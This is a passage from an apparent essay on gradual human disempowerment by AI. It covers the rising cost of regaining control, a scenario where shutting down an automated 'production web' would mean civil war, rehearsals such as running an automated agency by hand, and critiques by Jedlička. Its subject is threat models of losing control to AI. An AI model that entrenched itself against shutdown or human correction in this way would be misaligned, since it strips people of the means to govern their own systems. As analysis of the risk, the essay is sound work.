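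That ability could fade slowly. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that organisations that replace staff with AI also lose the skills needed to understand, repair and govern their own systems. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), by Subramanyam Sahoo, imagines a democracy around 2049 in which elections still take place, but representatives merely ratify what algorithms recommend. Each decision made without human judgement leaves people less able to contest the next one. In one of Critch's stories, some people ask their governments to shut down the production web, but the governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

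A threshold of this kind has no natural cutoff either, because the cost of regaining control can rise a little every year. Most societies would probably give up 1% of their output to regain it, but few would give up half. The cost also depends on who acts. A country that restricts AI alone may fall behind its rivals, while countries that all restrict it together would keep their relative positions. Kulveit and colleagues add that the more valuable a restricted use of AI is, the harder companies will try to evade the restriction.

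The only conclusive evidence would be a serious attempt at reversal that failed, but rehearsals would be a safer test. A government could have officials run an automated agency by hand for a month each year, or order an automated company to move 5% of its spending to a different purpose and check what it does. Failure would be a strong warning, while success would be weaker evidence, since the company might lose almost nothing by complying with a small, planned test.

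People may also resist much earlier than these scenarios suggest. Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse, so that society in their account slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they appear. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that the usual means of correction are among the things people would lose. This seems plausible for the later stages, but in the early ones people still have votes, money and jobs that employers need done.

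Jedlička also proposes a different kind of threshold, the "social singularity", a sudden break in society that happens because people expect a technological one. A healthy bank can fail in a day if its customers believe it is about to. Similarly, fear of losing control to machines could set off a major conflict while machines still absorbed only a small share of output. That break might be much easier to date than a gradual loss of influence, but its date would depend on people's beliefs about AI as well as AI's capabilities.
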